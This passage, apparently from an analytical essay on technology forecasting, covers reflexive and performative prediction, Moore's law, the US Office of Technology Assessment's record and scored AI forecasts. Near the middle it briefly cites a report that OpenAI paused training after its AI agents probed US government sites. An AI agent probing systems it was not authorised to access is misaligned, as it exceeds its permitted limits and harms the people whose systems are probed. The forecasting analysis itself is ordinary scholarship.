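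Politics played a clearer role in Germany. The government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors soon after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and the last three in April 2023. The plants were already built and cheap to run, so construction costs can't explain the closures.

With supersonic airliners, cost was the more important cause. The British and French Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound and entered service in 1976. Airlines had taken options on more than 70, but only 14 flew passengers commercially. The last retired in 2003, and nobody has offered a supersonic airline service since.

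In 1964 the US government had aircraft make 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City to see how people would react, and about a quarter of residents said they couldn't learn to live with the booms. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land.

Two comparisons suggest that Concorde would have struggled even without the American ban. The ban never applied over the Atlantic, Concorde's best route, yet only British Airways and Air France bought the plane, with heavy subsidies from their governments. It used several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. The Soviet Union, where protesters had no such influence, flew its Tu-144 over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata but stopped after 55 passenger flights. Still, without the ban, manufacturers might have sold more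 planes and spread development costs more widely, so regulation may have removed the chance of a cheaper second generation, an effect that is harder to see than a cancelled order but may be larger.

In both cases the technology worked. A forecaster in 1970 who predicted that airliners could fly at twice the speed of sound was right, but anyone who extended the trend in airliner speeds to 2000 was badly wrong. Speeds improved only while somebody would pay for it.

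### Forecasts that change what they predict

People respond to forecasts of a technology as well as to the technology itself. Because of this *reflexivity*, a forecaster can change the outcome just by publishing.

The sociologist Robert Merton described the simplest form of a prediction that makes itself true in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). A rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. In an earlier essay, Merton had described the opposite, a prediction that defeats itself. Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer. According to Merton, this prediction encouraged workers to organise, and their unions then slowed or prevented their impoverishment.

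In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, proved that a public forecast can be accurate even if people react to it. The forecaster has to choose a forecast that comes true after people have reacted to it.

Suppose a technology will arrive between 0 and 30 years from now, whatever anyone publishes. If the published forecast is 0, the arrival time can't be lower than the forecast, and if it is 30, the arrival time can't be higher. So if the arrival time changes without any jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 30, the two must be equal for at least one forecast. Mathematicians call that value a *fixed point*.

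For example, let F be the published forecast in years and T the actual time to arrival. Suppose that a shorter forecast attracts investors, who bring the technology forward:

T = 6 + 0.4 × F

If the forecaster publishes a forecast of 15 years, the technology arrives in 6 + 6 = 12 years. If the forecaster then revises the forecast to 12 years, it arrives in 10.8 years. Only a forecast of 10 years comes true, since 6 + 4 = 10.

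Now suppose that a short forecast alarms the government instead, which imposes restrictions:

T = 14 − 0.4 × F

If the forecaster publishes 5 years, the restrictions delay the technology to 14 − 2 = 12. The fixed point is again 10. But the two cases differ in how wrong a bad forecast looks. A forecast of 5 is five years from the fixed point in both. In the first it produces an arrival in 8 years, so the forecaster is wrong by only three. In the second the error is seven. In general, if each extra year of forecast changes the outcome by b years, then

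T − F = (1 − b) × (fixed point − F)

Scores therefore overstate the accuracy of self-fulfilling forecasts (b above 0) and understate that of self-defeating warnings (b below 0), so a warning that leads to useful restrictions could score worst of all.

The theorem proves only that an accurate forecast exists. Finding it requires knowing how people will react, which means modelling the consequences. Revising the forecast after each error works in both examples because each new error is 40% as large as the last. It fails if people react too strongly. With T = 25 − 1.5 × F, the accurate forecast is still 10, but a forecaster who starts at 9 will revise to 11.5, then 7.75, then about 13.4, moving further from 10 each time.

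There may also be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that stays correct once published, if reactions change abruptly at some threshold. Suppose the government restricts the technology whenever the forecast is 8 years or less, so that it arrives in 12 years, and otherwise leaves it alone, so that it arrives in 6. No single published number is right, because a forecast of 8 years leads to arrival in 12 and a forecast of 9 leads to arrival in 6. The forecaster could still publish the conditional forecasts, 12 years with restrictions and 6 without. A bank run has the opposite problem of too many fixed points, because "the bank will survive" and "the bank will fail" can each come true if people believe it.

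### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when they trained models to make predictions about people. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default, the bank might charge a higher interest rate, which might make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out the theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

They let the distribution of outcomes depend on the model that makes the predictions. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the outcomes it produces, which is the modern form of the fixed point. They proved that repeatedly retraining the model on new data leads to a stable one if people's reactions are weak enough compared with how sharply the loss function penalises errors. For the equations above, with squared errors, their condition is that b lies between −1 and 1.

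They also separated stability from *optimality*, meaning the lowest error that any model could achieve once its own influence is counted. The two can differ. For example, a forecast could be so frightening that the government bans the technology for exactly 30 years. If the forecaster had predicted that the technology would arrive 30 years after a ban, the forecast would be perfectly accurate, while any calmer forecast would leave the date uncertain. A forecaster paid only for accuracy would then have a reason to cause the ban. Good scores are therefore not enough to show that a forecaster understood the technology.

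### Moore's law as a roadmap

Moore's law is the best-known example in technology of a forecast that influenced its own outcome. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years.

From 1992, the American chip industry turned Moore's law into a schedule. Its roadmap listed the component sizes manufacturers should reach by each date, up to 15 years ahead, and the problems they had to solve first. This helped because chipmaking depends on many companies being ready at the same time. A maker of printing equipment gains nothing by being ready for smaller components if the materials and chip designs aren't. Moore said in 1996 that the trend had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company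 believed it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the trend.

The semiconductor industry beat its forecast. The 1994 roadmap put components of 0.18 micrometres in 2001, but the 1997 edition moved them up to 1999. In *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy* (2001), the economist Dale Jorgenson wrote that the product cycle shortened from three years to two in 1995. One likely reason is that each company could see in a public schedule which date it had to beat. Fierce competition at the time could have had the same effect without a roadmap, so this evidence is only suggestive.

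The roadmap can't explain most of Moore's law, since the trend was already 27 years old when the roadmap began. Companies kept the trend steady by hiring more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of components took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If companies had kept the same number of researchers, progress would have slowed greatly.

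Industry belief in a forecast was not always enough to make it come true. Intel's "10 nanometre" chips reached large-scale production in 2019, around three years late, although everyone in the industry knew the schedule. The last edition of the international semiconductor roadmap came out in 2016.

### Have AI forecasts moved investment or policy?

There are many anecdotes about forecasts reaching policymakers. For example, US vice-president JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. But a politician may read a forecast without acting on it, or cite it to support a decision already made. Sarma and colleagues write that models of AI progress "increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI", but they offer this as a reason to test the models, not as a measured result.

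*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term US bond yields fell on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. Investors therefore do revise their expectations about the distant future in response to AI news. But this news was about models that already existed, so the study doesn't show that a published forecast of when AGI will arrive would move markets. It also doesn't show that the change in yields affected spending on AI.

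The best-documented effect on training is OpenAI's summer slowdown. OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face attack and to preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. The evidence about Astra was a prediction of capability, but it came from an internal test rather than a published timeline, and we can't tell whether OpenAI would have slowed down without the attack. In a policy statement, OpenAI also cites a longer-range forecast, the possibility that AI will improve itself, as grounds for "extreme caution", and says it will work for international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

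The same forecast can push other people the opposite way. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that when reporters asked President Trump about AI dangers in September 2026, he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. A prediction that AGI is five years away may lead a safety team to ask for a pause, an investor to pay for a data centre and a government to race. In the equations, b could be positive for one group and negative for another, so an overall effect near zero could be the sum of two large opposing effects.

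Researchers could better measure how published forecasts affect people's decisions. They could show a new survey's median date to a random half of a group of investors or officials, then ask the whole group about their plans. Survey organisers could also announce the release time in advance, as statistical offices do with inflation figures, so that economists could check whether share prices move in the minutes after the release. AI Impacts could try either method with a survey round it has not yet published.

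## What does the record of technology assessment offices show?

Legislators can employ people to study a technology and its effects instead of waiting for companies and researchers to publish forecasts. *Technology assessment* is the study of how a technology is likely to affect society, with special attention to effects that are unintended, indirect or delayed. The best-known organisation to practise it was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which the US Congress created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995.

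Around 1970 Congress had to decide about supersonic airliners, missile defence and the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline, and it depended on the president's agencies for technical facts. Many members wanted a source of their own. Under the law that created it, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was also meant to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in just over two decades.

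### The seven-step method

In 1970 the White House's Office of Science and Technology and the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, began to develop a general method for such studies. O'Neill (1971), in *A Technology Assessment Methodology*, tried it out on computer networks. It had seven steps:

1. Define the task.
2. Describe the relevant technologies.
3. State assumptions about society.
4. Identify the areas of life that the technology might affect.
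5. Make a preliminary analysis of the impacts.
6. Identify possible actions.
7. Revise and complete the analysis of the impacts.

The split came after the second step. Jones (1972), in *Generating Social Impact Scenarios*, included the *future* state of the technology in that step, so the analyst forecast the technology before working out how society would respond to it. The last step returned to the impacts, but no step returned to the technology forecast. For example, an analyst following the method would ask how much a privacy law would protect privacy, but not whether it would slow the development of computer data banks by making them more expensive to run.

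O'Neill knew that social conditions could speed up or slow down a technology, that the technology could then change those conditions, and that it wasn't obvious where the process would settle. But the study took only six person-months, so O'Neill listed the main social conditions without modeling the interaction. The study still included a good warning that people should expect serious abuse of citizens' rights unless someone developed safeguards for computer networks. O'Neill could give that warning without estimating how many computers there would be or when.

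Tracing impacts was harder than the list of steps makes it look. Jones gave the example of man-made fabrics, which reduced demand for American cotton. Black farm workers in the South lost their jobs as a result, and many moved to northern cities. The ninth and last consequence in the chain was the election of Black officials in those cities. Jones was describing events that had already happened. A forecaster who gave each consequence an 80% chance, assuming that the one before it had happened, would have given the last a 13% chance (0.8⁹). Jones suggested attaching a probability, a size and a delay to every link, and thought that a realistic scenario might need a hundred links or more.

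### Why OTA gave up on a formula

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) held hearings in 1976 on how companies and agencies were using technology assessment, and summarised them in *Technology Assessment in Business and Government* (1977). Dale Compton, Ford's vice-president for research, testified that the process "tends to assume an existing technology" and then explores what would follow from using it. He wanted experts to agree on the technical facts before the social analysis began. Bell Canada had used the MITRE method for one study, but the witnesses had no agreed set of techniques. OTA concluded that each assessment should fit the decision it was meant to inform.

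By the 1990s OTA's staff had stopped looking for a formula. *Technology Assessment* (Blair, 1994), written by one of OTA's assistant directors at the time, described a consensus that none was possible. Instead, OTA followed a routine in which a committee chair asked for a study, a panel of experts and interested groups advised on it, and as many as a hundred outsiders reviewed the draft. A study typically took 18 to 24 months and had direct costs of about $500,000. OTA didn't ask the panel to agree, because Congress probably wouldn't have needed the study if agreement had been possible. The final report usually set out options and their consequences without recommending one.

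Events had also damaged confidence in long-range prediction. *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment* (Van den Ende, Mulder and colleagues, 1998) reports that the oil crises of the 1970s made many assessments worthless, often on subjects that had seemed barely related to energy. Technical forecasts failed too. One forecaster predicted in 1970 that glass fibre would replace synthetic fibres in tyres, but it never caught on.

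OTA also did less early warning than its founders had intended. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, Blair recalls that OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, drew up a list of priorities for studying the future. The members of Congress on OTA's board, many of them committee chairs, saw the list as a threat to the work they wanted done at once. OTA therefore spent most of its time on questions that committees had already raised.

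That made OTA's work less visionary but sometimes more useful. In the 1980s OTA studied whether the electricity system would fail if Congress allowed more competition between power companies. It found that the system could keep working if the change was made carefully, and Blair says events proved this right. Because the question specified a policy, the answer was a conditional forecast that a legislator could act on. But the forecast depended heavily on how carefully the change was made. California opened its market under badly designed rules and had rolling blackouts in 2000 and 2001.

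### Two reports from 1982

Some reports from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) give numerical forecasts for specific years, so we can compare them with what happened. Two from 1982 cover both what a technology could do and how much people would use it. *Implications of Electronic Mail and Message Systems for the U.S. Postal Service* contains forecasts to 2000, as does *Increased Automobile Fuel Efficiency and Synthetic Fuels*, which is about ways to reduce oil imports.

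| Subject | OTA's expectation in 1982 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fully electronic messages | More common than electronic messages printed for delivery well before 2000 | Correct |
| US mail in 2000 | 70 to 110 billion pieces | 208 billion |
| Postal workforce in 2000 | 20 to 25% below the 667,000 of 1980 | About 788,000 career staff, plus temporary workers |
| Average new car in 2000 | Probably above 51 miles per gallon with strong demand for efficiency, perhaps 40 or less with weak demand | 28.5 |
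| Motor fuel from coal and oil shale in 2000 | 1 to 5 million barrels a day at best | Almost none |
| US oil production in 2000 | 7 million barrels a day or less | 7.7 million |
| Net US oil imports in 2000 | Could still be 4 to 5 million barrels a day or more | 10.4 million |
| Electric cars | 20% of cars improbable for several decades | Correct (about 1% after forty years) |

OTA's judgment that two-thirds or more of the mail *could* be handled electronically was a claim about capability, and it looks right. OTA also expected total mail volume to peak within ten years and to fall below its 1981 level of 110 billion pieces during the 1990s. Volume peaked in 2006, at 213 billion, and was still about 112 billion in 2024, so OTA was right about the direction but about thirty years early.

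Underestimating economic growth explains only part of the error. In its most generous case, OTA assumed that mail would grow by 3% a year without electronic competition. At that rate it would have reached 193 billion pieces in 2000, so OTA expected electronic services to take more than 80 billion pieces, but they took far fewer. OTA had treated electronic messages mainly as a substitute for paper, but computers also helped to create mail, because advertisers could use computerised address lists. Advertising mail grew from about 30 billion pieces in 1980 to 90 billion in 2000.

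OTA did notice one feedback, in which falling mail volume leads to higher prices, which may drive away more customers. Suppose first-class mail falls from 60 billion pieces to 50 billion, and each piece brings in 20 cents and costs 13 cents to handle. The Postal Service then loses $700 million that used to pay for fixed costs such as post offices, and has to raise prices by 7% to recover it from the remaining mail. OTA wrote that the exact nature of this feedback was unknown. Modelling it would probably have made the forecast worse, since it would have lowered a predicted volume that was already too low. This supports the practical claim in one respect, because adding a correct feedback to a wrong forecast of adoption can increase the error.

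In 1981 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, made the same mistake. Its *Implications of Electronic Mail for the Postal Service's Work Force* warned that electronic mail could significantly reduce the number of postal workers by 2000. FedTech's *The Postal Service's 30-Year Relationship with Email* (2013) credited the government with having known since 1982 that email would disrupt the Postal Service. That is too generous, because a postmaster planning how many people to hire in the 1990s needed to know when the disruption would come, and the predicted date was wrong.

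The Postal Service had also invested in a partly electronic system. Its E-COM service, which ran from January 1982 until 1985, let companies send messages electronically to one of 25 post offices, where staff printed them and put them in envelopes. According to *E-COM*, by the letter carriers' union NALC, customers had to send at least 200 messages at a time. OTA thought RCA's forecast of 25 billion such messages a year was too high and advised planning for a range of 7 to 17 billion after twenty years, with slow growth at the lower end.

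In the energy report, OTA made most of its forecasts conditional. Cars would probably average more than 51 miles per gallon only if buyers kept demanding efficiency, and buyers stopped doing so when oil prices collapsed in 1986. The forecast for weak demand, "40 mpg or less", was correct but loose, since any figure up to 40 would have fit it. OTA also wrote that fuel economy was limited by what carmakers thought customers would buy rather than by technology.

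Later evidence mostly supports OTA on this. The economist Christopher Knittel estimated in 2011 that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% between 1980 and 2006 if cars had kept their 1980 weight and power. It rose by only about 15%, because carmakers used better engines to build heavier, faster cars. A 60% rise would have put the average new car in the high 30s of miles per gallon by 2006, so OTA's forecast for 2000 was still too optimistic, though it also assumed that buyers would move to smaller cars.

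Synthetic fuel is a clearer case of a capability that people chose not to use. South Africa made motor fuel from coal throughout this period, so the process worked. OTA warned that if the government withdrew its financial support, production was unlikely to reach even the low estimate for 1990, and perhaps not the low estimate for 2000. In the mid-1980s, Congress abolished the corporation that provided the support. OTA's conditional forecast proved correct, but anyone who had read "1 to 5 million barrels" as an unconditional prediction was badly misled.

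In both reports, OTA's largest errors were about changes in what people would buy or use. It did much better on oil production, which depends heavily on geology. But it was also right about how few people would drive electric cars. In these reports, its forecasts of adoption failed when it expected a large change in behaviour within twenty years.

Nobody appears to have systematically scored the forecasts of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) measures success by other things, such as awards, uses in legislation and the 48,000 reports the government printer sold in 1980. It credits OTA with early warnings, and claims that OTA's studies of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe between 1985 and 1990 made clear that the end of central planning was inevitable. That claim is of little value without a list of the warnings that proved wrong. Two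 reports out of hundreds can't establish a success rate either, especially since many of the others set out options without numerical forecasts for specific dates. But those two reports do show that a well-funded office with extensive outside review could be right about what a technology could do and wrong by a factor of two about its effects.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British researcher David Collingridge gave a general reason for such failures in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time people can see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

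The two halves of the dilemma have different causes. Early on, nobody knows how people will use a technology or what harm it will do. Later people know both, but by then companies have built factories, customers have arranged their lives around the product, and many people have an interest in keeping it. For example, a city planner in 1900 could have laid out streets for almost any kind of transport but couldn't have predicted traffic jams. By 1970 planners could measure the jams, but removing their cause would have meant demolishing suburbs.

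People can use the dilemma to argue for or against forecasting capabilities separately from their consequences. If nobody can foresee consequences early, a forecaster might as well predict capabilities now and consequences later. But a forecast of consequences that arrives after the design is fixed can change very little.

Some consequences have been foreseen, so "cannot be foreseen" is also too strong. O'Neill warned about data banks in 1971, and OTA foresaw in 1982 that electronic messages would replace letters. In both cases the direction was easier to foresee than the date or the size of the effect. Whether such partial knowledge is enough to act on depends on how quickly the cost of change rises. Suppose a fix costs $1 million during design and $10 million after launch, and that a harm has probability p. If the later fix is certain to work and the harm before then is small, waiting costs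 p × $10 million on average, so acting early is cheaper when p is above 10%. An estimate as rough as "somewhere between 20% and 60%" is then enough to justify acting early. This calculation can't be made for harms that nobody has thought of.

Collingridge recommended keeping decisions easy to correct, for example by avoiding technologies that take decades to build and are hard to change afterward. He didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

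### The Dutch reply

Researchers in the Netherlands concluded instead that if effects become visible only in use, and designs are easiest to change before use, the people who will use a technology or be harmed by it should help design it. This approach is called *constructive technology assessment*. Schot and Rip, in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, describe it as a shift from assessing the impacts of new technologies to broadening the way people design them.

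Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, objects that ordinary assessment examines options that engineers have already designed, and so assumes that design develops by itself and that the public can influence only how people apply the result. Schot disputes this causal claim, arguing that what users want and what a technology can do develop together. For example, early telephone companies marketed the telephone as a practical tool for businesses and households and tried to discourage chatting, until they realised that customers would pay for it.

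Schot's best-documented case began with a Dutch government programme on sustainable technology in 1993. One project looked for protein foods that could replace meat. Representatives of companies, universities, supermarkets, consumers, environmental groups and ministries met three times. They described how people might use the new foods, negotiated about taste and values, and wrote down minimum standards for a meat substitute. The process showed that developers had paid too little attention to taste and texture, which helped redirect the research. Several of the companies and universities then started new research programmes.

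Schot acknowledges that the participants treated eating habits as fixed and never discussed whether people's ideas about food might change. The later research programmes did not continue the constructive approach. Most other projects in the programme left out users altogether, partly because managers felt they had to offer businesses concrete technical options to keep their funding.

The case is good evidence that future users can change what developers work on before there is anything to buy. Feedback can therefore begin before adoption, and a forecaster who looks for it only once sales begin may miss it. However, the case has no comparison group, and an ordinary tasting panel might also have found the problem with texture. A new research programme also doesn't show that anyone ate less meat.

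Van Merkerk (2007), in *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies*, planned a stricter evaluation for lab-on-a-chip technology, which shrinks laboratory tests onto a small device. The evaluation compared four versions of a workshop and checked two months later whether participants had broadened their thinking. But no evaluation of this kind can show what would have happened to the technology without the workshops.

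Proponents of constructive assessment reject forecasting capabilities separately from consequences, but they don't offer a joint forecast instead. Schot accepts that technological development is unpredictable, and advises project managers to look for effects throughout the work and leave designs open to change. This advice is useful to someone designing a meat substitute, but not to a minister who needs to know how many postal workers there will be in twenty years.

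### OTA's successors

Congress closed OTA during wider budget cuts. In the Statecraft interview, Blair says that OTA mainly served committee leaders, so the many new members elected in 1994 hardly knew it. He also says that its reports often came too late. Its approach lasted longer in Europe. Van den Ende and colleagues list parliamentary offices in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, France and Denmark, as well as one for the European Parliament.

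Some of these offices involve the public much more than OTA usually did. The Dutch government set up a technology assessment organisation in 1986, which did much of the early work on constructive assessment. After an evaluation in 1992 it turned towards serving parliament and public debate, and became the Rathenau Institute. In 1993 it brought together a panel of 15 members of the public, who questioned experts about genetically modified animals over three days and wrote a closing statement. *The Rathenau Institute's approach to participatory TA* describes such panels as a supplement to expert studies. A panel can reveal objections that an expert forecast may miss, but it is too small to predict how the wider population will behave.

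In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) took over part of OTA's work. The Congressional Research Service counts 16 technology assessments by GAO between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 GAO opened an office for science and technology and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. Blair considers GAO very good at auditing government programmes, but tells Statecraft that it hasn't reproduced the peer review and access to outside experts that made OTA's assessments strong.

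OTA's old timetable of 18 to 24 months per assessment is hard to defend for AI. If the length of software task that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would grow between 35-fold and 116-fold during an assessment, and a description written at the start would be badly out of date by the end. The German parliament's office published a background paper on ChatGPT in April 2023, less than five months after the chatbot's release. A short paper can describe a new system in time for a debate, but that schedule leaves little time for original research into the system's effects.

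GAO's reports on generative AI have followed nearly the same order as the MITRE method. GAO published one on the technology and its commercial uses in June 2024, one on training and deployment in October 2024, and one on environmental and human effects in April 2025. In the April 2025 report, GAO concluded that it was difficult to make definitive statements about the risks because the technology was changing quickly and developers did not disclose some key technical information. The first reason is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, but the second could have been addressed without waiting for the effects to appear, because developers already had the information and Congress could have required them to provide it.

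## Which have forecasters predicted better, capabilities or consequences?

The Office of Technology Assessment's two reports from 1982 were more accurate about what technologies could do than about how much people would use them, but two reports are a small sample. Other researchers have scored larger sets of forecasts, which test the practical claim better.

A direct test of separate forecasting would compare capability forecasts by people who had modelled the consequences with those by people who had ignored them. The scored records don't include that comparison and can only show which kind of forecast has been more accurate. That still matters because Narayanan and Kapoor separate capabilities from consequences on the grounds that technical progress is more predictable than its social effects.

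### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the scale: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for wrong, and 5 for "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. Hines, a futurist who later graded the list alone, found that 49% had clearly come true and another 25% had come close.

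Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted bets at odds of up to five to one. Five-to-one odds imply a probability of 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each innovation on the main list a higher probability.

According to Albright's abstract, about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, but no more than 50% were correct in any of the other eight fields, which included materials, defence and aerospace.

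Albright's scale doesn't show whether a forecast failed because nobody could build the thing or because nobody wanted it. The four lowest-rated forecasts include both kinds of failure. Two were about human hibernation, which doctors could not achieve. A third was inexpensive and reasonably effective missile defence, which engineers could not provide at a low price. The fourth was the use of nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and similar work. The United States and the Soviet Union had both made large holes this way, so the main obstacle was that people didn't want the fallout. The economist John Kay gives another example, automated grocery stores, which he judged feasible but unwanted.

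One of the four highest-rated forecasts, "pervasive business use of computers", was about adoption. The list is therefore not clear evidence that adoption was harder to predict than feasibility.

Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends in which falling costs let more people learn about a technology and contribute to it, which keeps the trend going. This supports the practical claim but not the causal one. If computing is the model, the most predictable capabilities were in a field where use contributed strongly to further progress. Forecasters could extrapolate the trend because this feedback was steady.

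In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked predictions that Americans made during those fifty years and found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technological change. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were coming true, and experts were hardly more accurate than non-experts.

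Wise's study is the best historical evidence that capabilities are easier to forecast than consequences, but accuracy varied widely by field. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that Wise sorted the predictions into 18 areas, and that the share that proved right ranged from 18% for housing to 78% in the best area. Wise used only predictions clear enough to grade. If people describe social effects more vaguely than inventions, the study left out more of their predictions about effects, and nobody knows how those would have scored.

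### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast how far AI would get by the end of the year, and 421 did. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Forecasters could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Subject | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held |
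|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
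| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a solution by human experts. The revenue figures are annualised, meaning one month's revenue times twelve.

At first sight, the table strongly supports the practical claim. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but it was off by a factor of two on revenue and three on public concern. Forecasters also judged their uncertainty well on most benchmarks, but their ranges for revenue were much too narrow.

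The forecasting error on Cybench supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI read forecasters' few dozen written explanations and suggests two reasons for the error. Some forecasters didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because the scores would attract scrutiny. This second group made their capability forecasts worse by factoring in a consequence.

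Four more questions were about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so no one could score the forecasts about it. Many forecasters had underestimated capabilities, doubting that a model could help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon.

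### Why the survey is weak evidence

The forecasts cover only one year, and the seven outcomes are all in the same industry, so they are not independent tests. For example, a new training method that raises scores on one benchmark will probably raise them on others.

The forecasters were also unusual. AI Digest recruited most of them through X and its own newsletter. About three-quarters had professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They probably follow benchmarks more closely than opinion polls, so pollsters might have predicted the polls better than the benchmarks.

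Part of the revenue error came from bad data. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the companies' combined revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the old data explain roughly 40% of the miss. The rest is forecasting error, because many people extrapolated annual growth of two or three times and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

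The size of the errors also depends on how we measure them. A benchmark score can't go above 100%, but revenue has no ceiling. Forecasters expected models to fail 38% of Cybench tasks, and the models failed 18%. Measured by failure rate, that forecast was off by a factor of 2.1, slightly more than the factor of 1.9 for revenue. The forecast of public concern was off by a factor of three, but by less than one and a half percentage points.

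Even the almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the final outcome, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it, so the two errors largely cancelled out.

Other forecasts for 2025 show a similar pattern. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote in the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on its numerical predictions had been about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%, but it slightly underestimated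 OpenAI's revenue. These forecasts aren't independent of the survey, since many of the same people were involved, but they do count against the common belief that technologists always expect AI to become useful sooner than it does.

### How the forecasts for 2026 are doing

AI Futures Project announced that AI Digest had run the survey again for 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue, productivity and public opinion. Those forecasts are for the end of the year, but Cotra has already checked some of hers.

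In January she expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March that already seemed clearly too low, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She forecast revenue of $110 billion for the three companies. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning a combined $105 billion or so a year, on You and Bye's figures, so this forecast will probably also be too low, even though Anthropic's accounting inflates its share. In 2025 she had overestimated most benchmarks and underestimated revenue, but in 2026 she seems to have underestimated both.

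Cotra had also listed ten tasks, an easier and a harder one in each of five categories. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each harder one. By 13 August AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, somewhat ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on track in video and logistics. She estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She noted that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

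The easier logistics task was organising a child's birthday party for about twenty guests. Cotra couldn't tell whether agents could already do it. She thought they might be able to with a better harness and a bigger budget than anyone would want to spend on a child's party. A capability forecast can therefore be hard to score when nobody has a reason to use the capability, even though the definition doesn't mention use.

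The *AI 2027* predictions also look better than they did in January. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, though the scenario's authors had since removed some old predictions from the comparison. Their largest error was about a consequence, public concern about AI. They also announced that their future forecasts will assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Those forecasts will be harder to score, since OpenAI has already paused training twice this year.

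### Capability forecasts that were years too late

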